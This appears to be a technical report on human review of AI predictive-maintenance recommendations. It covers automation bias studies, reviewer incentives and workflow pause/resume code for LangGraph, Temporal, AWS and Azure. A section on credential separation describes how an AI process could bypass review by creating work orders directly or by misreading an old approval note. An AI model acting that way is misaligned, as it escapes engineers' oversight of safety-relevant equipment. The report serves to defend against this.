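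*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight simulator experiment in which pilots had to deal with an engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so even though other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

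Experience seems to protect reviewers only partly from wrong AI recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These results don't predict error rates in a hangar, because the AI was simulated and its suggestions were wrong far more often than an operator would tolerate from a real tool. But they suggest that wrong recommendations can mislead senior inspectors too.

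Over-reliance also seems to be worst for difficult decisions, where review matters most. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) summarises several experiments with AI tools that recommend a complete decision. People often relied on these tools appropriately when decisions were easy, but became much more over-reliant when decisions were difficult. Over-reliance also grew with repeated use, even when people used the AI in brief sessions over a longer period. A reviewer who did well in training may therefore do worse after six months on the job.

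The paper's explanation is that reviewing a finished recommendation takes effort and is separate from people's own reasoning. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that automation bias tends to be stronger when a tool recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis. The truck tool that Harris and Yellen studied only predicted breakdowns, which may be one reason technicians used it well. An operator could have its AI tool report "debris is rising and resembles early bearing wear" and leave the choice of action to the engineer. This would be somewhat less convenient, and engineers would need time to work out the action.

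Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish people who never look at the evidence against the AI's recommendation from people who look at it and follow the AI anyway. A good packet mainly helps the first group. An inspector who has read the 25-hour limit and still approves 50 hours, assuming the AI must know something, needs a clear rule that the tool cannot override the manual.

Little of this evidence comes from maintenance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a chat assistant with a graphical display for industrial tasks, but it measures participants' stated willingness to rely on the system, which may differ from what they would do when given a wrong recommendation.

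### What helps reviewers catch mistakes

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants interpreted radiographs alone before receiving the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students).

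These losses are much smaller than those in the mammogram experiment, but the images and readers were different, and the study compared the same people's answers before and after the feedback. We therefore can't tell from it how much recording a first answer helped. Some people still abandoned a correct first answer, so recording one doesn't fully protect them.

Recording the reviewer's first judgement is still worthwhile for a full review. The reviewer then has to check the manual and the readings before seeing the recommendation. The record also shows when a reviewer changes their mind, which the operator needs to know to calculate the rates above. This takes time, though, and is probably not justified for a short review of a worn bearing with a test run afterwards.

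Warnings also help, but they don't fully protect people from the AI's errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which people classified images of tissue samples from fictitious patients, with help from a fictitious AI that made systematic mistakes. In the first, some participants read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others read the equivalent statement that it was right 80% of the time. Those who read about the errors followed fewer of the wrong suggestions. A general warning about AI errors and biases also reduced how much people picked up the AI's bias. In the third experiment, the warning gave some protection, but people with AI help still made more errors than people who worked alone.

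A review packet could use this by stating how often the tool's past recommendations of the same type were wrong. "Wrong in 6 of the last 50 debris alerts" would probably make a reviewer more careful than "88% accurate". The operator needs accurate records of past outcomes to do this, and a new tool won't have any.

Earlier work by Vicente and Matute also found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes when they later classified samples without it. If the same happens in maintenance, a reviewer's first judgement becomes less independent after months of working with one tool. That is a reason to choose a second reviewer who doesn't use the tool every day, and to have reviewers regularly assess some cases without it.

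What the software is called might affect how well reviewers catch its errors. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports an experiment in which managers checked work attributed to an AI "tool" or an AI "employee". The label made little difference for most managers. But among the roughly 23% whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, the "employee" label reduced error detection by about 16%. This subgroup result may not hold up, but calling the software a tool is an easy precaution.

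Checklists are a natural suggestion because the industry already uses them widely. In the flight simulator, pilots made the fatal mistake three times as often when the checklist was automated, which suggests that it matters who does the checking. If the software ticks "deadline within manual limit", the reviewer has to trust one more output. The reviewer should instead have to enter something that requires looking at the evidence, such as the limit and the page it came from. Typing "25" next to a proposal of 50 makes the problem hard to miss. Reviewers may still learn to fill in such fields without thinking, particularly if the answer is nearly always the same.

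### Refusing good advice

Maintenance staff also reject advice that they should follow. Van Oudenhoven, Van de Calseyde and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0*, note that earlier research has repeatedly found decision-makers rejecting advice from predictive maintenance systems. They draw on the literature and interviews with six experts to identify four things that help people accept such systems: trust in the model and its makers, control over the decision, enough mental capacity to consider the advice, and giving the decision to the right part of the organisation. A review gate gives people control, but too many recommendations can use up their mental capacity.

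*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends measuring both how well people catch AI errors and how well they leave correct output alone. If only caught errors counted, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. But wrongly rejecting a recommendation to inspect is usually riskier than wrongly rejecting a recommendation to defer, so encouraging reviewers to be "more sceptical of the AI" could make some decisions more dangerous. It would be better to teach them to be sceptical of whichever option leaves the equipment running without a check.

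Reviewers also respond to how their managers treat them. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* describes a laboratory experiment by researchers at the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin. Participants received advice from an AI and could follow it or use their own judgement. Other participants, acting as managers, then set their bonuses. The managers gave smaller bonuses to those who had overridden the AI, even when they had put in more effort and reached a better decision. The researchers concluded that fear of this penalty leads people to follow the AI against their own expertise. TechRadar doesn't report the size of the penalty, and a laboratory bonus is a weak substitute for the career pressure at an airline, where a manager may have to explain why an aircraft was grounded.

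Good reviewers can also look bad when most of the AI's recommendations are right. Suppose 5 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and a careful reviewer rejects 4 of those 5 along with 10 of the 95 good ones. A manager checking the 14 rejections would find that 10 were mistaken, and might conclude that the reviewer should trust the AI more. But a colleague who approved all 100 would have let through 4 more wrong recommendations, each of which could have hurt someone.

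The operator should therefore judge reviewers on whether they examined the evidence and gave a sound reason. It shouldn't set targets for how often they agree with the AI or how many decisions they make per hour, and it should pay them the same whether they approve or reject. Managers responsible for keeping equipment running should not set reviewers' bonuses. When a rejection turns out to be unnecessary, the operator should tell the reviewer so they can learn from it, but should not hold it against them if their concern was reasonable.

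### The reviewer's options

If the screen offers only "approve" and "reject", a reviewer who agrees with the inspection but not with its deadline has no good choice. A gate needs five options:

| Option | What it means | What the reviewer enters | What the software must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | The action and deadline are right as proposed | The limit that applies and where it comes from | Pass on exactly what the reviewer approved |
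| Edit | The action is warranted, but something in it is wrong | The new value and the reason | Keep the original and check the new version against the same rules |
| Reject | The action is not warranted | The reason and what should happen to the warning | Keep the alert open until someone resolves it |
| Defer | The reviewer will decide later | A time for the decision and the reason | Keep the equipment's existing limits in force |
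| Ask for more evidence | The packet is not enough to decide on | What is missing and who should get it | Send the request and keep the deadline running |

People may confuse deferring the decision with deferring the repair. A reviewer who clicks "defer" on the engine recommendation has not agreed to let the engine fly longer, and the 25 hours continue to run. The button would be clearer if it read "decide later". Approving a recommendation to postpone a repair, however, does let the equipment run longer.

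Reviewers can also ask for more evidence to avoid a difficult decision, so the software should show how much of the remaining time the request will use. If an oil sample takes two days to analyse and the manual's deadline is three days away, the reviewer can still ask for it, but someone should reserve a place in the hangar at the same time.

People reject recommendations for different reasons. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives the example of a plant operator who ignores an alert to replace a pump because she wants to find out whether the prediction is right. She may have a spare ready. The paper presents this as a useful way to learn about the AI system, and it probably is when the pump's failure would only cost money. On safety-relevant equipment, the same experiment would put people at risk. The reason field should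 distinguish "I think the AI is wrong" from "I want to see what happens", and the second should not be an acceptable reason at the approval gate.

The paper also suggests that after a rejection, the AI system could ask the user to propose changes to its data or rules. This could improve the tool, but the software should save the decision before asking. If every rejection led straight to a questionnaire about the AI's thresholds, busy reviewers would find it easier to approve.

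#### Defaults, bulk approval and time pressure

The same problem arises when one decision takes more effort than another. If approving takes one click and rejecting takes a form with six fields, the screen favours approval. Requiring the reviewer to enter the applicable limit in either case reduces this difference. No option should be selected in advance, and the "approve" button should be the same size and colour as the others.

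The most dangerous default is the one that applies when nobody responds. If a system approves recommendations left unanswered for 24 hours, they can take effect without human review on the busiest days, when reviewers are most likely to miss something. Automatic rejection isn't safe either, because it could discard a warning about a failing bearing. When time runs out, the software should alert another authorised person and keep the existing limits in force.

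Bulk approval lets a reviewer select many recommendations and approve them with one click. Thirty engines with the same proposed inspection may look alike in a list, but one may have a recent bearing repair and another may have missing data. Bulk approval lets the reviewer accept all 30 without considering these differences. If a recommendation requires a full review, the software should accept only one decision at a time. It can still group similar cases so that the reviewer reads the manual page once and then goes through the engines individually. Bulk rejection needs the same restriction, since it could dismiss 30 warnings at once.

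Jovchevski and colleagues list workload, time constraints and the way an organisation distributes accountability among the factors that influence automation bias. They also argue that it may be wrong to call errors automation bias when an unreasonable workload causes them. That seems right for maintenance. If an operator gives an inspector 60 full reviews in an eight-hour shift, or 8 minutes each, and the inspector misses a wrong deadline, the main fault lies with the schedule.

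The packet should show the real deadline for the equipment, but not a countdown for the reviewer's response, which would only encourage haste. If the queue is too long, the software should put the cases with the least time left first and warn a supervisor that more reviewers are needed.

### Reviewing the engine 2 recommendation

The engine recommendation needs a full review, so the software shows the packet in two stages. In the first, the reviewer sees the readings, the manual page, the engine's history and the list of missing data, but not the tool's summary, its proposed action and deadline, or the list of alternatives.

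The debris level has risen over the last ten flights, and the history shows no recent work that would explain metal particles in the oil. The software's list shows that no vibration readings arrived from the last two flights, so the reviewer can't use the earlier normal readings as evidence that the bearings are still fine. The reviewer finds the row for this debris level in the manual, enters a limit of 25 flight hours, and records a first judgement that a borescope inspection is needed before hour 12,425.

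The software then reveals the tool's proposal of hour 12,450, places it next to the reviewer's figure and highlights the difference. It also shows the alternatives and what a delay could cause. The reviewer considers asking for another oil sample, but decides that the result would not change the need to look inside the engine. The aircraft has flown 4 hours since the reading, so 21 remain, or a little over two and a half days at 8 hours a day.

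The reviewer chooses "edit", changes the deadline to hour 12,425 and gives the manual page as the reason. The change makes the action more cautious, so it doesn't need a second person. The reviewer also asks a technician to find out why the vibration readings stopped, as a separate job that doesn't delay the inspection.

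## Pausing the workflow for review and resuming it afterwards

Suppose the AI tool produced the engine 2 recommendation at 10 p.m. and the reviewer decided at 10 a.m. the next day. The software has to hold the case for those 12 hours without letting a work order go out, then resume at the right step when the decision arrives.

### Why a program can't wait in memory

A program can keep everything it needs in memory while it shows the recommendation and waits, if the answer comes within seconds. Over 12 hours, the program may crash, the server may restart or an engineer may install an update, and each of these wipes the memory. LangChain, the company that develops the LangGraph library for building AI agents, lists this loss among its users' common problems. LangGraph's in-memory storage loses every saved workflow when the process restarts, so LangChain recommends a database for production.

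After such a restart, the reviewer might click "approve" and see nothing happen. Temporal, which makes software for long-running workflows, gives the example of a website that goes down while a user is approving a payment. The company can ask the user again, which is confusing if they remember approving, or assume they approved and risk an unauthorised payment. An airline can't assume approval for an engine, and asking again uses up some of the 25 flight hours.

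The alternative is to save the case to a database and let the program end. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes a platform at Tencent that works this way. An AI agent helps run the systems that recommend products to customers. When a training job fails, the agent proposes a fix and sends a card to an employee, and its process exits. The employee's answer starts a new process, which reads the saved state and continues. The pilot had only 16 runs from two test accounts over eight days, so it is weak evidence of how people would use the cards. One run was still waiting at the end because the tester never answered. A saved case uses almost no computing resources while it waits, which also makes it easy to forget, so the software has to remind people about it.

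### The steps of a pause

In the engine example, a pause and resumption would go like this:

1. The workflow saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of its state. It includes the recommendation, the review packet and the step that comes next.
2. The workflow issues a review request with its own identifier, such as ENG2-DEBRIS-12400. An engine can have several open recommendations, so "engine 2" would not be specific enough.
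3. The program stops.
4. The review service, which is the software that shows packets and collects answers, receives the reviewer's decision.
5. The review service checks the reviewer's authority against the operator's list of who may approve what, and stores the decision if the check passes.
6. A new process loads the checkpoint.
7. The workflow continues with the next step.

Developers can easily leave out the authority check, because the workflow runs without it. In the basic sample code in Temporal's *Approval Pattern*, the approver's name is a field in the incoming message, and the code copies it into the result. Temporal advises developers to verify the approver's permissions, but they have to write that check themselves. Anyone who can send a message can put the chief inspector's name in it, so the review service should take the name from the reviewer's login.

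### Pausing and resuming in LangGraph

A LangGraph developer divides the work into steps, called nodes, which read and update a shared state. A checkpointer saves that state as the work proceeds. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, each checkpoint contains the current values, the nodes due to run next, a timestamp and a link to the previous checkpoint.

The listing below handles the engine recommendation. It leaves out the imports, the definition of the state and the database connection.

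```python
def ask_reviewer(state):
    decision_id = interrupt({                  # save the state and stop
        "request_id": state["request_id"],     # ENG2-DEBRIS-12400
        "packet": state["packet"],             # readings, manual page, gaps
    })
    return {"decision_id": decision_id}        # runs only after an answer

def request_work_order(state):                 # a separate, later step
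    order = work_order_service.issue(          # this service checks the decision
        decision_id=state["decision_id"],
        key=state["request_id"] + "/inspect",  # the same key on every attempt
    )
    return {"work_order": order}

builder = StateGraph(State)
builder.add_node("ask", ask_reviewer)
builder.add_node("order", request_work_order)
builder.add_edge(START, "ask")
builder.add_edge("ask", "order")
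graph = builder.compile(checkpointer=postgres_saver)

case = {"configurable": {"thread_id": "ENG2-DEBRIS-12400"}}
graph.invoke(recommendation, case)                  # 10 p.m.: runs, saves, returns
graph.invoke(Command(resume="DECISION-88"), case)   # 10 a.m.: in a new process
```

At 10 p.m., the first `invoke` runs the graph until it reaches `interrupt`. LangGraph saves the state and returns the request and the packet to the calling program, which passes them to the review service and ends. At 10 a.m., after the reviewer has decided, the review service starts a new process that calls `invoke` with a `Command` containing the text "DECISION-88" and the thread identifier from the first call, which LangGraph uses to load the saved case. The `interrupt` call returns "DECISION-88", and the graph then requests the work order.

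To resume the workflow, the review service needs to send the thread identifier and the reviewer's answer in a `Command`. If it passed the answer as ordinary input instead, LangGraph would apply it to the saved state and start again from the first node, and the reviewer would probably see the same request a second time.

The resume value in the listing is only a reference to a decision that the review service has already stored. When approval happens in an outside system, LangChain similarly recommends that the workflow treat the resume value as a sign that the operator has come back, and look up the decision in that system. The lookup matters because LangGraph passes on whatever value the caller supplies. Since version 1.2.12, developers can have LangGraph check the form of the value, for example that a limit is a number, but this doesn't establish who sent it.

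A complete version would also send rejections to a step that keeps the alert open. If the reviewer postpones the decision, the review service leaves the graph paused.

### How one approval creates two work orders

The listing requests the work order in a separate node because LangGraph resumes by running the whole paused node again from its beginning. On this second run, the `interrupt` call returns the answer instead of pausing.

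Suppose a developer wants the reviewer to see a draft work order, and creates it just before the pause:

```python
def ask_reviewer(state):
    draft = cmms.create_work_order(state["proposal"])  # runs at 10 p.m. AND 10 a.m.
    decision = interrupt({"draft": draft, "packet": state["packet"]})
    return {"work_order": draft, "decision": decision}
```

At 10 p.m., this code creates work order 7001 with the AI tool's deadline of hour 12,450, and the reviewer sees it the next morning. When the reviewer answers, the node restarts and creates work order 7002, and the workflow attaches the decision to 7002. Work order 7001 stays in the maintenance management system with the wrong deadline, and a planner could schedule the inspection from it.

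A developer could miss the duplicate work order in testing, because the graph returns only one work order and reports no error. The duplicate appears only in the maintenance management system.

Calling `interrupt` in a loop makes the duplication worse. An older version of LangChain's guide validated a person's answer this way, repeating the call inside one node until the answer was acceptable. The current guide warns against this because each resumption repeats all the earlier rounds. If the reviewer mistyped the limit twice and got it right the third time, the node would run four times, and the code above would create four work orders.

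The first fix is to put the action in a later node, as in the main listing. The node with the pause can then run any number of times without creating anything. LangChain also suggests placing the action after the `interrupt` call in the same node, but a separate node is safer because adding a second question to that node later would bring the problem back.

The later node can still run twice, because LangGraph reruns it if the program crashes after the maintenance management system has created the work order but before LangGraph has saved the result. The second fix is to make the action idempotent, so that running it several times has the same effect as running it once. The program sends a unique key with the request, and the maintenance system stores the key with the work order. If the same key arrives again, the system returns the existing work order instead of creating another.

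The key has to be the same on every attempt but different for every approved action. A random key generated inside the node would change each time the node ran, so it would not prevent duplicate actions. A key such as "engine 2 inspection" would block the next legitimate inspection a month later. The listing avoids both problems by combining the request identifier with the name of the action.

Some maintenance systems may not accept such keys. In that case, a small service in front of the maintenance system can record each key in a database that rejects duplicates. This is safer than having the program check for an existing work order first, because two copies of the program could check at the same moment, find nothing and both create one. If the service loses contact with the maintenance system halfway through, it should search for the work order before trying again, and refer the case to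 a person if the result is unclear.

Each external action needs its own protection against being repeated. On the Tencent platform, creating a training job and starting it are separate calls. The scheduler rejects a second request to create a job with the same label, but Ao and colleagues acknowledge that a repeated start call could in principle launch the same training run twice. In maintenance, the equivalent might be ordering the same bearing twice for a single work order.

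### Several reviews at once

An operator with many engines will have many reviews open at once. The simplest arrangement is to give each recommendation its own thread, so that a decision about engine 1 cannot resume the case for engine 2.

One recommendation can also need two reviews, for example when an operator wants to postpone work on a corroded pressure vessel until a shutdown in two years. The two reviews can run as parallel nodes, each with its own `interrupt`. LangGraph gives every interrupt an identifier, and the program resumes both nodes by passing each identifier with its answer. The review service can hold the first answer until the second arrives, which also keeps the second reviewer from seeing the first decision.

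Putting several `interrupt` calls in one node is riskier, because LangGraph matches answers to calls only by order. Suppose a reviewer is asked "Is the inspection warranted?" and then "Is the aircraft safe to fly until then?", but the node sometimes skips the first question. If the reviewer answers "yes" to the inspection and the node skips that question when it reruns, LangGraph could apply the "yes" to the question about flying. Each node should therefore ask only one question.

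### Temporal, Step Functions and Durable Functions

LangGraph is mainly for AI agents. General workflow engines can also pause to wait for a person's answer, and they differ in what they do when it arrives.

| Engine | What it stores | Longest pause | What runs again on resumption | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The state after each step | No time limit | The paused step, from its beginning | The AI agent already runs in LangGraph |
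| Temporal | A history of the workflow's events | No time limit, but at most 51,200 events or 50 MB | The workflow code, with recorded results in place of finished steps | Long cases with reminders, escalation and several reviewers |
| AWS Step Functions | The state between steps | One year | Nothing, unless the developer has set up retries | A fixed sequence of steps at an operator that uses AWS |
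| Azure Durable Functions | A history of calls and their results | No time limit | The workflow code, with recorded results in place of finished steps | Workflows written as code at an operator that uses Azure |

#### Temporal

Phillip's *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows* describes how Temporal pauses a workflow while waiting for a decision. The process running the workflow hands it back to Temporal's server and uses no computing power on it during the pause. The decision arrives as a message called a Signal. A process then reruns the workflow code from the start but takes the results of finished steps from the workflow's history, so it returns to the pause with the same information as before.

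This works only if the code makes the same choices every time it runs. A workflow that reads the computer's clock directly might take a different branch on the second run, so Temporal provides its own functions for times and random numbers. Code that affects the outside world belongs in separate steps called activities. Temporal may retry an activity after a crash, so an activity that issues a work order still needs a unique key. Phillip estimates that an approval with reminders and escalation produces about 40 to 80 events, so the size limit should rarely matter.

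When a program sends a Signal, the server confirms receipt, but not whether the workflow accepted it. Temporal also offers Updates, which can check a message before accepting it and return an answer or an error. An Update suits a review gate better, because a reviewer who changes a deadline needs to know whether the change was accepted.

Temporal's sample escalation code rejects a request if nobody answers in time. Developers who copy it for a maintenance gate should change it to keep unanswered requests open.

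#### AWS Step Functions

AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions* explains how Amazon's cloud service pauses a workflow with a task token, a string of characters that identifies the waiting task. The workflow gives the token to the review service, which returns it with the decision. The token doesn't identify who made the decision. It should stay inside the review service and never appear in an emailed link.

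The workflow can wait for up to a year, which is long enough for a review. It would fail if it stayed open until the pressure vessel's shutdown in two years, so it is better to end the workflow once the decision has taken effect and track the work in the maintenance management system.

Developers can set a shorter limit, after which the task fails if the workflow has received no message. AWS's example uses 10 minutes, which is too short for almost every review. After a timeout, Step Functions generates a new token, so the review service has to replace the old one.

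The operator also has to choose a Standard workflow rather than an Express one. According to AWS's *Choosing workflow type in Step Functions*, Express workflows last five minutes at most and can't wait for a token. Standard workflows run each step only once unless the developer has set up retries. AWS deletes their history after 90 days, so the operator has to store the decision record elsewhere.

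#### Azure Durable Functions

Microsoft's equivalent is an external event with a particular name, such as "Approval". Microsoft's *Handle external events in durable orchestrations* says that operators can safely unload the application while a workflow waits for the event. When the event arrives, the workflow reruns its code using the stored results, much as in Temporal. Microsoft recommends setting a timer alongside the event so that the workflow can escalate if nobody answers.

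If the review service sends an event to a workflow identifier that doesn't exist, Azure discards the event. The sender gets no reply from the workflow even when the identifier is valid, so an approval sent to a mistyped identifier could be lost without anyone noticing. The review service should confirm that the workflow has resumed, and alert someone if it hasn't.

#### Whether an engine is necessary

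A small plant may not need any of these products. If each case has one recommendation, one review and one work order, a database table of review requests can be enough. The AI process adds a row and ends, the reviewer's decision updates the row, and another program issues work orders for approved rows. Phillip argues that such systems grow into a database, a scheduler, a notification service and reconciliation code that someone has to maintain. He is writing for a company that sells the alternative, but the argument is reasonable once a gate needs reminders, deadlines and second reviewers.

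### Keeping the AI process from issuing work orders

A pause does not by itself prevent the AI tool from acting. If the process that runs the AI can log in to the maintenance management system and create work orders, a programming mistake or unexpected model output could bypass the review. The AI process should therefore have no password, access key or other credential that can issue or change a work order. A separate service should issue the work order, and only when there is a valid approval.

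| Component | What its credentials allow | What they must not allow |
|---|---|---|
| AI process | Reading sensor data, histories and manuals, and submitting review requests | Recording a decision, or issuing or changing a work order |
| Review service | Recording the decision of a logged-in reviewer | Issuing a work order |
| Work order service | Issuing a work order for a stored approval | Recording or changing a decision |

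In the engine example, the work order service receives only the identifier DECISION-88 and the key. It then:

1. fetches the decision from the review service's database, which the AI process cannot write to
2. confirms that the decision is an approval or an edit, from someone with authority over this engine type and this action
3. confirms that the approval is still valid and that nobody has used it for another work order
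4. issues the work order with the equipment, action and deadline in the decision

The deadline of hour 12,425 therefore goes straight from the reviewer's decision to the work order. The AI process never handles the deadline, so it can't substitute its own figure of 12,450. If the workflow carried the deadline in its own state, an error there could undo the reviewer's correction. LangGraph lets programs edit saved state, which helps fix problems but makes the state alone weak evidence of what someone approved.

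#### Why an instruction to the model is not enough

Giving the model full access and instructing it to "always ask an engineer before creating a work order" is much easier, but it doesn't guarantee review. If the model followed the instruction in 999 of 1,000 cases, an operator with 150 safety-relevant recommendations a month would still have almost two a year take effect without review. The model might also misread an old note such as "approved by chief engineer, proceed" as permission for the new job. With separate credentials, the system would refuse the resulting request and log it.

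LangChain describes an approach between these two, in which the developer puts the `interrupt` call inside the tool that creates work orders, so the workflow pauses whenever the model uses that tool. This is much better than an instruction, because ordinary code triggers the pause. However, the credential is still in the same process. If the model can run code or has another tool that can edit any record, it may create or change a work order without triggering the pause.

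The decision about when to pause also has to stay outside the model. In an example agent that Temporal updated in October 2026, a language model proposes an action and the workflow waits for a person only if the action is "deemed risky". For maintenance, the engineers' sorting rules should determine which actions count as risky.

A chat assistant should have its own account, with fewer rights than the planner who uses it. If it acts under the planner's login, it can do everything the planner can, and the maintenance system will record its actions as the planner's.

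The separate service costs money to build, and no AI recommendation can become a work order while it is down. People should still be able to issue urgent work orders under their own names. Separation also does not protect against an administrator who holds all the credentials or a reviewer who approves the wrong thing. An auditor can test the separation quite easily by using the AI process's account to try to create a work order in a test copy of the system, which should reject the attempt.

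### When something crashes

A crash can interrupt the process between any two steps, and the symptoms depend on where it happens.

| When the crash happens | What people notice | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first checkpoint | The sensor raised an alert, but no case exists | Record each alert in a separate database before starting the workflow |
| After the checkpoint, before the review request goes out | The workflow is waiting, but no reviewer has the request | Regularly compare paused workflows with open requests |
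| After the reviewer decides, before the workflow resumes | The screen shows "approved", but no work order appears | Store the decision first, then retry the resumption until it succeeds |
| After the work order goes out, before the workflow saves the result | A second work order appears | Use a unique key |

A crash before the first checkpoint is the hardest to notice because it leaves no record. The JavaScript edition of LangChain's *Checkpointers* warns that LangGraph can't distinguish a case that crashed this early from one that never started. A warning about engine 2 could be lost this way, so the program that receives alerts should record them independently and check that each one leads to a case.

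Developers can choose how promptly LangGraph saves its checkpoints, but the safest setting, "sync", works differently in Python and JavaScript. In Python, LangGraph finishes writing each checkpoint before the next step starts, while in JavaScript later steps can begin before the write is complete, so a crash can still lose recent checkpoints. A team that moved its approval gate from Python to JavaScript and kept the setting would have less protection against that loss.

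A crash can also leave a file half written. Part of the Tencent platform checks for this with a hash, a short value that is computed from the data and changes if the data changes. If the hash doesn't match, the software does not resume. This is the right choice for a review gate too, because a half-loaded case might be missing the reviewer's edit.

### Duplicate clicks and competing decisions

The workflow may receive the same approval twice, either because a reviewer with a slow connection clicks "approve" again or because the software delivers one click twice. Microsoft warns that Azure can deliver the same event more than once after a crash or restart, and Temporal gives a similar warning about Signals. Each click should therefore include the request identifier and a decision identifier so that the software can recognise and ignore repeats.

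With Step Functions, a second click causes an error. AWS lists the same *SendTaskSuccess* error, "TaskTimedOut", for expired tokens and closed tasks. A reviewer who double-clicked could therefore see a timeout message even though the first click had worked. The review service should instead look up the stored decision and show, for example, "already approved at 10:02".

A repeated click is more dangerous when a case needs approval from two people. Azure queues an event if the workflow isn't waiting for it yet. Suppose the pressure vessel workflow waits for an event called "Approval" from the first reviewer and then for another "Approval" from the second. If the first reviewer's click arrives twice, the duplicate could count as the second reviewer's approval. The same could happen in LangGraph if the program resumes the thread without specifying which interrupt the response is for.

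Giving each review its own event name solves part of the problem. The work order service should also check that the two decisions came from different people. Temporal's sample code for multi-level approval checks that an answer has arrived for each level but doesn't compare the approvers, so one person could approve at every level.

Two reviewers may also answer the same request at nearly the same time. For example, one changes the engine inspection deadline to hour 12,425, and two seconds later a colleague with the same packet open rejects the inspection. In Temporal's basic sample, each new Signal replaces the previous one until the workflow moves on, so the rejection could erase the edit. The first reviewer would then remember ordering an inspection that doesn't appear in the system's final result.

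The Tencent platform blocks a second answer only if both the card and the answer are the same, so an approval and a rejection of one card don't count as duplicates. Ao and colleagues state that the audit trail records both events when approvals arrive through two channels, but don't guarantee their order.

A database can prevent this by accepting a decision only if the request is still open, and closing the request in the same operation. The database handles one decision first, and the second reviewer sees a message that a colleague has already decided. The software should still store the second answer. If the two answers disagree, it should hold the work order and pass the case up, as with any disagreement between reviewers. Meanwhile, engine 2 still can't fly beyond hour 12,425 without an inspection.

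Showing reviewers that a colleague has a case open would avoid most of these collisions. The notice should expire after a while so that a reviewer who goes home with the case open doesn't block everyone else.

A decision can also arrive while the workflow is passing the request to someone else. In Phillip's sample code, when the first approver runs out of time, the workflow emails a backup approver, clears any stored decision, and starts waiting again. If the first approver answered while that email was going out, the code would erase the answer. The approver would see no error, because Signals don't return one. Developers who adapt this code should check for a late answer before clearing the stored decision.

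### Upgrading the software during a pause

At a busy operator, some reviews will be open whenever engineers install a new version of the software, so the new version may have to resume cases that the old version saved.

In Step Functions, a running workflow keeps the definition and access role it started with, according to AWS's *UpdateStateMachine*. The role's permissions and the functions the workflow calls can still change during the pause. *How to do blue-green deployment for Step Functions* (2019) gives an example in which a workflow expects the reply "Approved" from a function. A developer updates the function and the workflow together to use a different word. A workflow that was already running still looks for "Approved", doesn't find it, and fails. A reviewer would at least see that a valid approval had led to a failure. If the workflow had treated every unknown reply as an approval,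 a rejection could have led to a work order.

Temporal and Azure rerun the workflow code when a case resumes, so changed code still has to match the case's recorded history. If a developer adds a notification between two existing steps, an older case will reach the notification where its history records a different step, and the workflow engine will report an error. Microsoft warns that Azure workflows can also stay in the "Running" status indefinitely. An approved inspection of the aircraft engine would then never reach the hangar, while the status would suggest that nothing was wrong.

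LangGraph saves the workflow's state but not its code, and it matches answers to questions by order. If a new version of the code adds a question at the start of the paused node, the answer to the old question could go to the new one without raising an error. Other agent libraries have similar limits. CloudWeGo tells developers who use its Eino library to keep the graph identical when they resume it, and one Eino update required a special version for people with older checkpoints.

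Microsoft recommends attaching a version number to each workflow when it starts, so that new software can run the old steps for old cases. Another option is to run the old and new software side by side until the last old case has finished, which should take only days if most reviews are as urgent as the engine inspection.

If neither is possible, the operator should cancel the open requests and issue new ones with new identifiers. Reviewers will have to decide again, but this avoids applying an old answer to a question that may have changed. Before any upgrade, engineers should copy a paused case and resume it with the new software in a test system, because tests that start every case from the beginning would not reveal these faults.

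## Keeping an approval valid until the work is done

An approval can also become out of date even when the software works correctly. A reviewer approves one action on one piece of equipment, based on the evidence available at the time. If the deadline, the engine or the debris level changes afterwards, the work order service will still find a stored approval, but nobody has approved the work under the new conditions.

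### Tying the approval to its content

The operator first has to decide which details an approval covers. For engine 2, they could be:

| Detail | What the reviewer approved |
|---|---|
| Request | ENG2-DEBRIS-12400, version 2 |
| Equipment | The engine with a particular serial number |
| Action | Borescope inspection, following a named procedure in its current revision |
| Deadline | Hour 12,425 on the engine's counter |
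| Evidence | The hash of the review packet |

The serial number is necessary because "engine 2" is only a position on the aircraft. If the airline swaps the engine on Tuesday night, the approval must not pass to the replacement, and the old engine still needs its inspection wherever it goes.

Version 1 was the AI tool's proposal, and the reviewer's edit created version 2. The review service writes the details out as text in a fixed order and computes a hash of it:

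```python
def approval_hash(details):
    text = json.dumps(details, sort_keys=True)      # same details, same text
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
```

The software stores the work order's hash and the version number with DECISION-88. Before the work order service issues the job, it recomputes the hash from the work order it is about to send and compares it with the stored one. The software should repeat the comparison whenever someone edits the work order, and again when the technician starts the job.

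Suppose a planner moves the deadline to hour 12,430 because the hangar has a free slot then. The hashes no longer match, so the software blocks the change, saves it as version 3 and sends it to a reviewer. The version number identifies the proposal for people discussing it, but the software also needs the hash to detect changes made without a new version number.

The hash should exclude details such as the technician's name or the hangar bay. Otherwise trivial changes would need a new review, and reviewers would soon start approving them without checking. Developers also have to use one fixed format for each value, since "12425" and "12,425" produce different hashes. A matching hash shows only that the content is the same. Someone who can rewrite both the content and the stored hash can still hide a change, although chaining the hashes of successive records makes this harder.

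### Counting from the reading

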